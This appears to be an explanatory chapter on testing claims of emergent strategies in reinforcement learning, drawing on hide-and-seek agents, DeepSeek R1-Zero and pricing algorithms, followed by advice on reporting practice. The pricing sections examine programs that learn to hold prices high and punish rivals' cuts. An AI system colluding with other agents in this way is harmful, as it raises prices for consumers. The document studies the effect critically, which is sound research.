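| Stage | New behaviour | Episodes of training |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders run away, seekers chase them | from early on |
| Fort building | Hiders push boxes together and lock them to make a shelter | about 25 million |
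| Ramp use | Seekers drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in | about 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders first move the ramps far away and lock them | about 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter | about 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | later still |

At 240 steps each, 380 million episodes come to about 91 billion steps. The episode counts in the table are approximate. Baker and colleagues also report that ramp defence took 132.3 million episodes with their default settings, a fifth more than in the table. They had expected ramp defence to be the last stage, and no new strategy appeared for another 270 million episodes. An experiment that stopped during that period would have shown only four of the six strategies.

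The published reward curves show three runs and their mean. To follow the strategies, Baker and colleagues also measured how far the boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked, reporting the preparation phase separately. When the hiders started building shelters, they moved and locked many more boxes during preparation. Ramp movement in the main phase rose when the seekers started using ramps. Box surfing caused only a slight increase in box movement, so these measurements alone would hardly have revealed it, but it is clearly visible in recordings of episodes.

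### Reward against an opponent that is also learning

Apart from a penalty for leaving the play area, the seekers' reward is the negative of the hiders', so the two average to zero in every episode, however much both teams have learned. Each team's reward curve shows only how well that team does against its current opponent.

The Elo rating system from chess can show how misleading this is. If one side's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, its expected share of the points is

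1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Suppose the hiders and seekers start with equal ratings and each team gains 400 points during training. Both reward curves stay flat because each team still gets 50% against the other, although either would now get 91% against the opponent it started with. If the hiders' share later jumps from 50% to 76%, they are rated 200 points above the seekers. This could be because the hiders gained 200 points or because the seekers lost 200.

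A researcher can tell these apart by testing the hiders from before and after the jump against the same saved seekers. Testing against several different sets of seekers is best, because a new strategy may help against some opponents and hurt against others. For example, hiders who spend their preparation time locking boxes could do worse against seekers who have never learned to surf.

Baker and colleagues say that reward is not a sufficient measure of progress when several agents learn together. They consider ratings such as Elo more reliable, but note that a higher rating can come from a new strategy or from better use of an old one. In their own curves, the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had discovered surf defence, probably because teams of one or two hiders often did not have time to lock every box. A reader who saw only the curve would have concluded that the hiders were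 getting worse.

### How much the hide-and-seek agents learned

The recordings and object measurements are good evidence that the agents built shelters and used ramps, but weaker evidence that they learned a general skill. Baker and colleagues gave trained agents five new tasks and let them continue learning. On three, the trained agents did slightly better than agents that started from scratch. On another, building a shelter around a cylinder, the trained agents reached the same final reward but took slightly longer. On tasks that involved moving objects, agents saved during the running-and-chasing stage, before any tool use, did about as well as agents from later stages.

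Another possible explanation for this result is that the researchers reset the last layer of each network before the new tasks, which may have erased part of what the agents knew about building. Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills were too entangled with the rest of the network to reuse easily.

The six stages also depended on the training conditions. With one agent per team, a fixed set of boxes, fixed starting positions and no walls, only two stages appeared. Agents trained with much smaller batches of experience never learned ramp defence. Competition probably mattered too, because in a separate comparison, agents rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations moved boxes much less when unfamiliarity was judged on everything they could observe. The main experiment was run only three times, so it is hard to say how reliably all six stages would appear.

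In a related game, the seekers had to collect food and the hiders had to protect it. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner before the seekers could move, then trapped them there with boxes. Both strategies would raise the hiders' reward, so anyone who looked only at the reward curve, without watching the agents, could easily have reported the expected one.

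### The "aha moment" in R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with GRPO. The starting point was DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had not yet been trained to answer questions. The model was rewarded for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. Training took 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question.

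The main plots show accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition and the average length of the model's answers during training. Accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, an increase far too large to be noise even with only 30 problems. Answers also became much longer, although the reward did not directly favor longer answers.

Accuracy and answer length both jump late in the curves, at update 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 tokens. DeepSeek attributes the jump to the new limit. A reader who did not know about the change could easily have concluded that the model had discovered a new way of reasoning.

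A higher limit could let the model finish answers that the old limit would have cut off, and it could also let the model learn from longer attempts. Testing the last checkpoint before the change under both limits would show how much of the jump required no further learning.

The "aha moment" is a different event. DeepSeek published an answer in which an intermediate version of the model tried to solve the equation √(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*. After some algebra, the model wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and began to re-evaluate its solution. DeepSeek also reported that the model's use of the word "wait" increased suddenly during training, and took this as a distinct change in how the model reasoned.

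The extract itself is weak evidence that reconsidering helped. Its algebra before the interruption is correct, and the first lines afterward repeat the same steps. The extract ends before the model reaches an answer.

### Reflection before training

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested whether the behaviour was new by giving DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero started, 500 mathematics questions in the format DeepSeek had used. The model already reconsidered its work in a fair number of answers, using phrases such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking." Nearly all the other base models they tested did so too.

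To count these answers, the researchers combined a list of phrases such as "re-evaluate" and "check again" with the judgement of another language model, GPT-4o-mini. Both methods make mistakes. For example, one answer contained "check again" only because the model was trying one number after another. The researchers left "wait" off the list because it produced too many false positives, which is a reason for caution about DeepSeek's count of the same word. The problem may be smaller in R1-Zero, whose answers are more orderly than those of untrained models.

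The count also includes any question for which at least one of eight answers shows reflection, so a model that reflects in 5% of its answers would be counted as reflecting on about 34% of questions. The count therefore shows that reflection existed before training, but is a poor measure of how common it was. Liu and colleagues did find that R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so the evidence supports the claim that reflection became more frequent, but contradicts the claim that it first emerged during reinforcement learning.

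Liu and colleagues also tested whether reflection made R1-Zero more accurate. For each question on which the model sometimes reflected, they generated 100 answers and compared those with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate. The model may reflect mainly when an attempt is already going badly, so this comparison cannot show that reflection is useless. They also note that reflection might help during training by leading the model to try more approaches.

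### Why the answers became longer

Longer answers might seem to show that the model had learned to think more carefully. Liu and colleagues point to another possible cause, which is that GRPO, as usually written, divides each answer's influence by its length. The push on each token is proportional to

(reward − group average) / (group standard deviation × answer length)

If half the answers in a group are correct, a wrong answer gets −1 before the division by length. Each token then gets −0.001 in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, but only −0.00025 in one of 4,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less strongly per token, and favours short correct ones.

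Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO. They compared the two algorithms on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With ordinary GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO made this growth much smaller and wrong answers considerably shorter, with similar accuracy. But its answers still got longer while the reward was rising, so the bias explains only part of the increase.

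It is uncertain how much the bias affected R1-Zero itself. The formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each answer as a whole and shows no division by length. Liu and colleagues' own measurements also give a mixed picture:

| Average length in characters | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 621 | 4,965 |
| Wrong answers | 1,039 | 8,206 |

Correct and wrong answers both became about eight times as long. If the bias had been the main cause, wrong answers should have lengthened more than correct ones. The comparison is imperfect because R1-Zero solved many of the harder questions that its base model had failed, and harder questions tend to need longer answers. The averages also leave out answers that hit the length limit.

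Chat templates can also lower the starting scores of Qwen models, which can exaggerate the gains from training. The template DeepSeek used lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy on five tests from 33.1% to 7.9%. Training on a suitable set of questions then raised it to about 40%, but about 25 points of that rise only recovered the accuracy lost to the template. This criticism doesn't apply directly to R1-Zero, because the template made DeepSeek-V3-Base better at answering questions.

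Later work has used more specific measures of behaviour. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which studied similar training in several other models, used GPT-4o to identify backtracking, verification, setting subgoals and going through cases one by one. It counted backtracking only if the model identified an error and changed its method, which is much closer to what people mean by an "aha moment" than the word "wait" is.

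Nobody outside DeepSeek can repeat the original run exactly, partly because the source of its training questions is unknown (*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, 2025). DeepSeek reported one run and no control with a different reward. The experiments with random rewards showed that a habit can become more common even when the reward does not favour it. An increase in reflection therefore does not prove that the model reflected more because doing so led to correct answers.

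### Programs that learned to charge high prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two competing firms that each left pricing to a learning program. In every period, each program chose one of 15 prices and received its firm's profit as a reward. Each product cost 1 to make. The firms would charge about 1.47 if they competed fully and about 1.93 if they acted as a single monopoly.

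The programs used Q-learning, which estimates how much profit each price will eventually bring. Each program kept a table with a row for each of the 225 possible pairs of prices in the previous period and a column for each price it could charge next. After each period, it updated one entry:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next row)

Here α sets the speed of learning and δ sets how much future profit counts. Early on, the programs chose prices at random. The chance of a random price then fell steadily. In the most closely studied setting, it was about 14% after 500,000 periods and 2% after a million.

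Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each setting. They stopped a run once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, which took 850,000 periods on average in a typical setting. In the setting they studied most closely, the programs ended up with 85% of the extra profit a monopoly would have brought.

The profit curve starts fairly high because random prices are above the competitive price on average, so two programs that have learned nothing already earn extra profit. Calvano and colleagues therefore compared the curve with what the programs would earn if they charged the competitive price whenever they were not choosing at random. Actual profits rose above this benchmark long before training ended.

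### The forced price cut

High profits alone don't show that the programs learned to collude. Economists usually say that firms collude only if they keep prices high because each expects the other to punish a price cut. The programs might instead have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable.

To distinguish the two, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained program to cut its price for a single period. The other program then lowered its price too, and both gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. In runs that had settled at 1.78, for instance, the other program cut its price to about 1.54. The forced cut reduced the long-run profit of the program that made it in more than 95% of cases.

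Other results also fitted this explanation. After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices even further before recovering. Calvano and colleagues argue that this makes sense as punishment but would be odd if the programs were merely drifting back to their usual prices. Programs that had no memory of the last prices, and so could not punish a cut, learned to charge close to the competitive price, as did programs that gave little weight to future profit.

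### High prices from a failure to learn

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes then reported high prices in simulations where punishment was impossible or pointless, because the programs either had no memory or were set to maximize only current profit. Each program could have earned more by undercutting its rivals but had not learned to do so.

Theoretical work supports this explanation. Xu and Zhao (2024) analyse a broad class of games, including price competition, and attribute high prices to insufficient learning rather than learned collusion. In *Learning to Charge More* (2025), firms settle on a high price when experimentation ends because they never learn the value of undercutting. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) also blame insufficient exploration in *Collusion by mistake*.

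Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) replied in *Algorithmic collusion* that both kinds of high price are real, and that which one occurs depends on how the programs explore. Asker and colleagues had set all the initial estimates far too high. A program that starts this way tries different prices until its estimates fall to realistic levels, then stops exploring. Calvano and colleagues repeated the experiment with both this method and random exploration, in a market where the product cost 1 and customers would pay up to 2. Without memory, programs that explored at random nearly always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while programs with inflated initial estimates settled much higher.

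This is good evidence that random exploration can teach a program to undercut when nothing else is profitable. The original experiments are also evidence against a simple shortage of exploration as the cause of high prices, since profits tended to be highest where exploration was extensive and learning was slow. But *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, describes other experiments in which enough random exploration removed the high prices, so the effect of exploration seems to depend on the details of the experiment.

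### The latest test of the punishments

Most recently, in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the original market and repeated the forced price cut. They confirmed the result, as the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of them. They then tested whether this pattern was really a punishment.

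First, they forced one program to raise its price. The rival lowered its price in 960 pairs, much as it had after a price cut. Epivent and Lambin had already reported such responses, and Calvano and colleagues had answered in 2023 that a strategy can punish any departure from the agreed price, though they called the behaviour puzzling. The result is therefore compatible with punishment, but it shows that the response is not specific to cheating.

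The return to the old prices was even weaker evidence. Once training stops, the last two prices determine the next two. In 914 pairs, all 225 possible starting points eventually led to the same prices or the same repeating cycle, so the programs would return after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found nearly the same thing in 92% of their runs and interpreted it as a sign that the programs could restart cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested pairs of tables filled with random numbers. The random pairs returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, compared with 99% for trained pairs, but took almost three times as long.

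The most important test was whether a program could earn more by cheating. For each program, the researchers calculated the best possible plan against its partner's fixed strategy. On average, this plan earned 17.5% more than the program's own strategy. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs already earned the maximum against their partners.

This result is compatible with the earlier finding that price cuts are unprofitable, because the two tests allow different kinds of cheating. In the original test, a program cuts its price once and then returns to its learned strategy, which is poor in situations the program rarely met in training. The other test allows the best plan, which can cut the price and then keep responding well to whatever the partner does.

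Calvano and colleagues had also calculated how far the programs fell short of a best response, and found an average loss of 0.2%. They concluded that even a clever opponent could gain very little. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that calculation changed only one price at a time and assumed the program followed its old strategy afterwards. If so, both figures can be correct, but the conclusion about clever opponents does not follow.

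The size of the possible gain is less certain because most of the 2026 runs, unlike the original ones, had a fixed length and regular restarts. When the researchers trained five pairs under the original rules, the average gain fell to 10.4%. Repeating the calculation on Calvano and colleagues' 1,000 runs would be a better test.

Some of the other new tests show that the programs had not learned a general method of collusion. When programs from different pairs met, their prices fell most of the way back to the competitive level. Many programs also undercut an unfamiliar opponent that would have cooperated until someone cheated. These tests cannot show whether each program's responses kept its original partner from cheating.

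The results may also differ for neural networks. In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), programs using deep Q-networks lowered their prices after a rival's cut but generally accepted a rival's increase. These responses look more like punishment than those of the table-based programs.

### How the three cases compare

The reports support the five claims to different degrees:

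| Claim | Hide-and-seek | R1-Zero | Pricing programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plotted reward rose | Yes at times, but this depends on the opponent | Yes | Yes, even compared with random pricing |
| The rise exceeds noise | Three runs shown separately | Yes | Yes, over 1,000 runs |
| Behaviour changed | Yes, in recordings and object measurements | Yes, with longer answers and more reflection | Yes, in the programs' tables and prices |
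| The new behaviour is the named strategy | Yes within the game, less clearly as a general skill | Reflection existed before training | High prices yes, effective punishment doubtful |
| Training caused it and would do so again | Probably, but only under some conditions | One run and no control | High prices yes, effective punishment doubtful |

The pricing study has by far the most runs, yet what to call its strategy is still disputed. The profit curve would look the same under either explanation. The forced price cut was more informative than extra runs would have been because it created a situation in which the explanations lead to different predictions. If the programs had merely failed to learn about undercutting, there would be no reason to expect a cut to usually lose money.

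Intervening also avoids a problem with only observing an agent. R1-Zero determines when it reflects, and it may do so mostly when it is struggling with a problem. A researcher could instead block the phrases it uses to introduce a reconsideration and measure how much accuracy falls. Blocking other, equally common phrases would show whether the interruption alone lowers accuracy. In hide-and-seek, a researcher could remove the ramps at the start of an episode. Hiders that lock ramps in response to seeing them should then use the extra time to secure more boxes, while hiders following a fixed routine might still run to the edge of the play area first.

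Interventions also need controls. Random tables returned to high prices after a forced cut 70% of the time, so seeing the same return in a trained pair raises the odds of learning over chance by a factor of only about 1.4. Calculating the best plan against each partner provides stronger evidence because it directly measures whether cheating would be profitable.

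## How papers report reward curves and what would make a claim checkable

Other economists could rebuild the pricing market and retest the programs' punishments. Readers of a reinforcement-learning paper can often check much less, because they have only a picture of a curve, sometimes without a full account of how the researchers drew it.

### What published curves leave out

In 2024 Huang and colleagues, who built the public collection of training records *Open RL Benchmark*, reviewed the learning curves in a selection of the field's key papers. They found no common practice on any point, and the papers almost never explained their choices. Some older papers did not state what the vertical axis measured. The horizontal axis showed training updates in some papers and steps or video frames in others.

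The shaded band around the curve usually showed one standard deviation. In one paper it showed half a standard deviation, in another the full range from the worst run to the best, and in a third a 95% confidence interval. Five papers left the band out or did not explain it. If ten runs have a standard deviation of 20 points, these four bands extend about 20, 10, 31 and 14 points, respectively, on either side of the mean, so the same runs can look consistent or erratic depending on the band. Several papers also smoothed their curves, but only one explained precisely how.

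Most papers shared no data beyond the printed curves. One group that wanted to compare its software with earlier versions of the IMPALA algorithm had to retrain those versions, because their developers had published only smoothed curves.

*Open RL Benchmark* holds about 25,000 runs, totalling more than eight years of running time. Each record includes the returns, the algorithm's internal measurements, all settings, the software versions and the exact command that started the run, with its seed, so anyone can redraw a curve with a different averaging window or repeat the run. The records also preserve sudden breakdowns in learning, which Huang and colleagues say papers usually leave out or average away. The collection is inconsistent in places because its software libraries use different names and test procedures.

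*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that some papers reported selectively, averaging only their best runs. It also describes an earlier experiment in which researchers split ten runs of one algorithm into two groups of five and got average curves that seemed to come from different algorithms.

In the most detailed recent count, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) checked 42 language-model papers that propose ways to work out which parts of a long answer or task earned the reward. The table shows what evidence of uncertainty those papers gave.

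| Evidence of uncertainty | Papers |
|---|---|
| Repeated training | 10 |
| Repeated tests of the same trained model only | 7 |
| Resampled test results or a significance test only | 2 |
| Unclear | 2 |
| None | 21 |

Ten of the 42 papers repeated training, and only those can show how much the result varies from run to run. They are 1 of the 15 papers on reasoning and 9 of the 27 on models that act over many turns or work in teams. The 42 papers are not a random sample, so these shares may not hold for the whole field. Zhang did not count how many papers released their training logs.

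Authors now state on conference checklists whether they report error bars, what source of variation the bars cover and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. They can answer "no" and give a reason, usually cost. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) cites a limited computing and financial budget, and *ToolSearcher* (2026) calls error bars too expensive to compute. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) adds that studies of this kind rarely report them.

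Readers can partly check a paper's claims even when they rest on a single run. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) relies mostly on single runs but releases its code, data and trained checkpoints, so readers can test them again. It gives confidence intervals, but intervals from a single run cannot show how much a second run would have differed.

### Design practices and the errors they prevent

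In their guide, Patterson and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same number of steps and plotting performance against steps instead of episodes. For example, one agent might spend 9,999 steps exploring a maze in its first episode, while another reaches the goal in 100. If the first agent then does very well in its second episode, a plot by episode makes it look like the faster learner, although it has had far more practice.

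Patterson and colleagues also warn about short time limits. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, early agents often needed a few thousand steps to finish their first episode. A later version of the task ends every episode after 200 steps and returns the car to its starting position, which helps agents that are stuck. When Patterson and colleagues tried limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps, the shorter limits made the same algorithm look better and more consistent. A paper therefore needs to state its time limit, and readers should not compare curves produced under different limits.

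Another recommendation is to do enough runs to see rare failures. About 5% of agents trained with the DQN algorithm did very badly on the PuddleWorld task. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including none of these agents, in which case the researcher would overestimate the average and underestimate the variation. About 20 runs were enough to show the variation in this case. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". Patterson and colleagues consider five runs too few for a strong claim in almost all cases, and even 30 can be too few when results are very uneven.

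Researchers should also choose their settings on one set of seeds and report results from another. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, the researcher runs each three times, and runs differ with a standard deviation of 10 points. The top-scoring setting will then score about 11 points above its true average. Fresh runs of that setting remove this error but don't show that it was the best choice, so Patterson and colleagues suggest repeating the whole search with new seeds to see how much the outcome changes.

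A related mistake, called pseudoreplication, is to treat measurements from the same run as independent observations. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a simulated network that sends a million data packets in one run. The packets share the same conditions, so they are not a million independent experiments. The remedy is to reduce each run to one number before calculating an interval. Similarly, a run of 60,000 episodes provides only one onset time.

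### When some runs never jump

A run that ends without a jump has no onset time. Suppose a researcher trains ten agents for 10 million steps each. Six make the jump, at 2, 3, 3, 5, 7 and 9 million steps, and four do not.

| Steps | Runs still waiting | Runs that jump | Share that has jumped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 3 million | 9 | 2 | 30% |
| 5 million | 7 | 1 | 40% |
| 7 million | 6 | 1 | 50% |
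| 9 million | 5 | 1 | 60% |

The six successful runs took 4.8 million steps on average, but it took 7 million steps for half of all the runs to jump. A shorter experiment would also lower the average for successful runs, making the same agents look faster. If the researcher had stopped at 6 million steps, only the first four jumps would have happened, at an average of 3.25 million steps.

Statisticians call the four missing onset times censored, because all that is known about them is that they are longer than 10 million steps. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can include such cases. Its basic tool is the survival curve, which here shows the share of runs that have not jumped yet. The usual estimate, named after Kaplan and Meier, is

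*S*(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × …

with one factor for each time up to *t* at which at least one run jumps. The number of jumps at that time is *d*, and *n* is the number of runs still waiting just before it. *Too much information* (2022) used the method for programs that solve logic problems, some of which were taking too long to finish.

When all runs have the same budget, as in the example, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is the share of runs that have not yet jumped. The formula is useful when runs end at different times. If one of the four unsuccessful runs had crashed after 4 million steps, counting it as a failure would give a 60% share of runs that jump by 10 million steps, and leaving it out would give 67%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of this share is 65%, because it includes the run until the crash.

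This works only if the reason for stopping is unrelated to how the run would have continued. A computer crash usually qualifies. If the researcher stopped the run because its curve looked hopeless, and was right, the estimate is too high.

Researchers already use these methods for the behaviour of trained language models. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), the event is an agent's decision to end an episode by making a claim, and agents that never do so are censored at step 20. The paper also reports the restricted mean, which is the average wait with each wait capped at the time limit. For the ten runs, the restricted mean is 6.9 million steps. An algorithm whose agents all jumped at 6 million steps would have a lower restricted mean, which is better, but would look slower if the researcher averaged only the successes.

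Intervals need some care with only ten runs. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) gives language models a version of the marshmallow test and calculates its intervals with Greenwood's formula. Applied to the ten runs, the simplest version of that formula puts the share that has jumped by 2 million steps between −9% and 29%. The conference checklist warns against error bars that include impossible values. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, is 2% to 40% by 2 million steps and 11% to 60% by 3 million.

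The median onset time is even less certain. With ten runs, its 95% interval extends from the second-earliest onset time to the second-latest, or from 3 million steps to somewhere beyond 10 million.

In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) plotted a similar curve for real agents. In one task, an agent moves around a grid and treats a simulated patient. Visiting three gene sites in the right order, with a second visit to the first site along the way, permanently changes the illness so that the symptoms tend to decline. The researchers trained five kinds of agents with 50 seeds each for 500,000 steps, and tested each policy on the same 50 episodes every 1,000 steps. They plotted the share of seeds whose agents triggered this change in most test episodes, with Wilson intervals.

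This share ended at 100% for the paper's own method, 68% for a neural network that saw the last four observations, and 50% for a simpler agent that could not remember which sites it had visited. The simpler agents triggered the recovery in 42% of their test episodes, but that average does not show whether every agent succeeded sometimes or some agents succeeded nearly always.

The experiment also shows a limitation of survival curves, which treat a jump as permanent. During the last 20 tests, 39 of the 50 neural networks dropped at least once from triggering recovery in at least 90% of episodes to triggering it in 20% or less. A survival curve would still count them as successes. A paper that claims agents acquired a lasting strategy should also report how many runs meet the criterion at each checkpoint, as Corazza and colleagues did.

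The paper plots smoothed results in its curves but gives the smoothing method, so a reader can work out how smoothing changes them. If an agent's success rate jumped from 0% to 100%, the smoothed value would pass 50% about 7,000 steps after the jump.

### A checkable version of the claim

In the example, "a pattern emerged after three million steps" is true of two runs out of ten. With some invented test results for the room with the key and the door, a checkable version might read:

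> We trained ten agents for 10 million steps each, with seeds 1 to 10, and no run ended early. Every 100,000 steps, we tested each policy on 200 episodes without exploration. Before the first run, we defined the onset time as the first of three consecutive tests with at least 50% success. Six runs met this criterion, at 2, 3, 3, 5, 7 and 9 million steps, and four did not. By 3 million steps, 30% of runs had met it (95% interval 11% to 60%). We also tested the six successful agents in episodes that began with the agent already holding the key, which never happened in training. They went straight to the door in 85% of these episodes at the onset time, compared with 5% a million steps earlier. In ten control runs with random rewards, no agent met the criterion. The raw records and all checkpoints are public.

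The regular tests add at most 10% to the number of steps. Each item supports one or more of the five claims in the original sentence, with the fifth split into its two parts, that training caused the change and that it would do so again:

| What the paper provides | What can go wrong without it | Claims it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The metric and what each axis counts | A running total looks like improvement | The reward rose |
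| A criterion chosen in advance | The researcher picks the most impressive date | The reward rose, by more than noise |
| Raw records | Nobody can try another averaging window or a change-point test | The reward rose, by more than noise |
| Checkpoints from before and after | Nobody can repeat or extend the tests | The rise exceeds noise, behaviour changed, the strategy has the right name |
| A behavioural test on unseen cases | A different strategy earns the same reward | Behaviour changed, the strategy has the right name |
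| All runs, including failures | One success in twenty looks typical | Training would do so again |
| Onset times with intervals | One date looks like a property of the task | Training would do so again |
| A control | The same change happens without the reward | Training caused it |
| The stopping rule | The run ended on a lucky score, or followed many failed attempts | The rise exceeds noise, training would do so again |

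The behavioural test is easier to interpret when the agent passes than when it fails. An agent that fetches the key in order to open the door might still get lost, and so fail, if it starts out holding the key on a square where it has never held it before.

Controls can be ambiguous as well. In a second task, involving traffic lights, Corazza and colleagues' method scored 64.2 and the neural network with four observations scored 46.1. The network could have scored lower because four observations were too few or because it had not learned to use them well. The second explanation is right, because they then found a fixed cycle of light changes that needs only four observations and scores 63.2.

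*StructRL* (2026) shows how to fix a criterion in advance. Before each set of runs, the researchers wrote the tasks, seeds, measures and decision rule in a file and stored its checksum, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. The paper reports one amendment, made after ten runs had started but before the researchers had looked at any results. A matching checksum shows that the file hasn't changed since the code was stored. To confirm that the plan came before the runs, an outsider also needs proof of when the code was stored, such as a dated public record.

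A criterion chosen in advance can still be too easy to meet. *StructRL* counts an agent as successful if it solves the task at two consecutive checkpoints. Each run has 25 checkpoints, with one test episode at each. An agent with a 20% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, would meet this criterion in 57% of runs.

Researchers will also notice things they hadn't planned to look for, and they can report that these were unplanned. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a study of models that learn from another model's judgements, lists the analyses the researchers thought of after seeing the data. For example, they noticed that the judging models rejected the capitals of former states as answers. They then wrote new questions about such capitals, with an answer list, before trying them on any model. The release also lists all 95 claims they tested, 43 of which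 held in both of the models they trained.

Raw records are most useful if readers can find the right one. The archive for *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) lists the source file and its checksum for each headline number, so a reader can trace the number without training a model.

The stopping rule has to cover abandoned runs too. If reward jumps in only 5% of runs, a researcher who tries 20 seeds has a 64% chance of getting at least one good curve to publish. Verma describes the field's published record as "the small fraction of runs that worked".

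Keeping track of abandoned attempts matters even more when a program runs the experiments, because it can try many ideas quickly. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) let a language model search for better ways to train spacecraft controllers. Before each run, the model must state a numerical result that would count as failure. One log lists the completed runs, and another lists every attempt, including crashes and invalid proposals. When the search ends, the researchers retrain the best version with fresh seeds and compare its advantage with the normal variation between seeds.

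### When a run is too expensive to repeat

Many researchers cannot afford to train a large model ten times. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which trained language models to reason in Greek, estimates that confirming its largest accuracy effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds for each version of the training. Confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

But the resources needed for repeats only partly explain why they are missing. In Zhang's audit, 39 of the 42 papers included an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a method to see whether it matters. Ablations usually require extra training runs too, and their results are hard to interpret if nobody knows how much two identical runs differ. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* recommends measuring this difference first, and reports that training the same model with three seeds took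 one additional run.

Those three runs also suggest that large changes in behaviour take fewer repeat runs to establish than small changes in accuracy. Accuracy varied between the seeds, but all three models reasoned in Greek every time, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words.

If even one repeat would take too much compute, the option that needs the least is to score saved checkpoints again. In the room, 1,000 new test episodes for one checkpoint before the jump and one after it would take at most 100,000 steps, or 1% of a 10-million-step run. This can show that the improvement was real and, with the right tests, what the agent learned, but not that another run would learn the same thing.

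*RE-0* (2026) trained a language model to write programs that control a robot. On a task called spill, the original model succeeded in 34 of 50 attempts and the trained model in all 50. The same trained model then succeeded in 49 of 50 new attempts, so its first score was not luck. But when *RE-0* repeated the training with two other seeds, the two resulting models each succeeded in only 33 of 50 attempts, so the training did not reliably produce the improvement. *RE-0* also repeated the training on four other tasks, where the gains held up with every seed.

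A researcher can also restart training from a checkpoint saved before the jump. If the jump came at 3 million steps in the only full run, the researcher could load the checkpoint from 2.5 million steps and train ten copies for another million steps each, using a different seed for each copy. This takes 10 million steps in total, compared with 35 million for ten complete runs to the same point.

If nine of the copies jump, the agent was probably close to jumping by 2.5 million steps. If the jump happened by luck and takes 10 million steps on average, only about one copy in ten would jump in the extra time. Restarting from earlier checkpoints would show when the jump became likely. The researcher could also train ten more copies with a random reward as a control.

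However, all the copies share their first 2.5 million steps, so treating them as ten independent runs would be pseudoreplication. They cannot show how often a new agent would get that far, and their results would look just as reliable if only one new run in a hundred reached a similar state.

Restarting can itself disturb training if the researcher saved only the network's weights and not the rest of the learning algorithm's state. Zhang discusses a similar problem with restarting an episode partway through, and recommends repeating branches that should be identical to measure how much they differ. In the example, the researcher could first check that the reward still jumps near 3 million steps in a copy with the original seed.

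The third option is to study a smaller version of the task, which allows comparisons that very few researchers could make with a large model. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports 1,558 runs with small models. Some runs continued for 1,400 training updates from models that had not started to improve, and others tested four restarts of 400 updates each. Comparing the two helps distinguish slow runs from stuck ones, since extra time should help a slow run, while a stuck one may need a restart.

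Small versions can also add variation that the large run does not have. Most of those experiments used ten separately trained starting models, each with its own seed for reinforcement learning, so their results mix differences between starting models with chance variation in the later training. A company with one large starting model would mainly want to know about the chance variation.

*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) used a model with 0.5 billion parameters, small enough to train with five seeds on a single consumer graphics card. The paper also recorded two predictions, with intervals, before generating the answers that would test them. But it used a shorter answer limit than the study it followed, and it warns against treating its training results as an exact reproduction.

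A late jump may also depend on model size. In the multiplication experiments, only the larger model learned five-digit problems when trained on those alone. Even many runs of the smaller model would have wrongly suggested that the larger one couldn't learn them. Small models are more useful for studying how a jump can happen than for predicting whether or when it will happen in a larger model.

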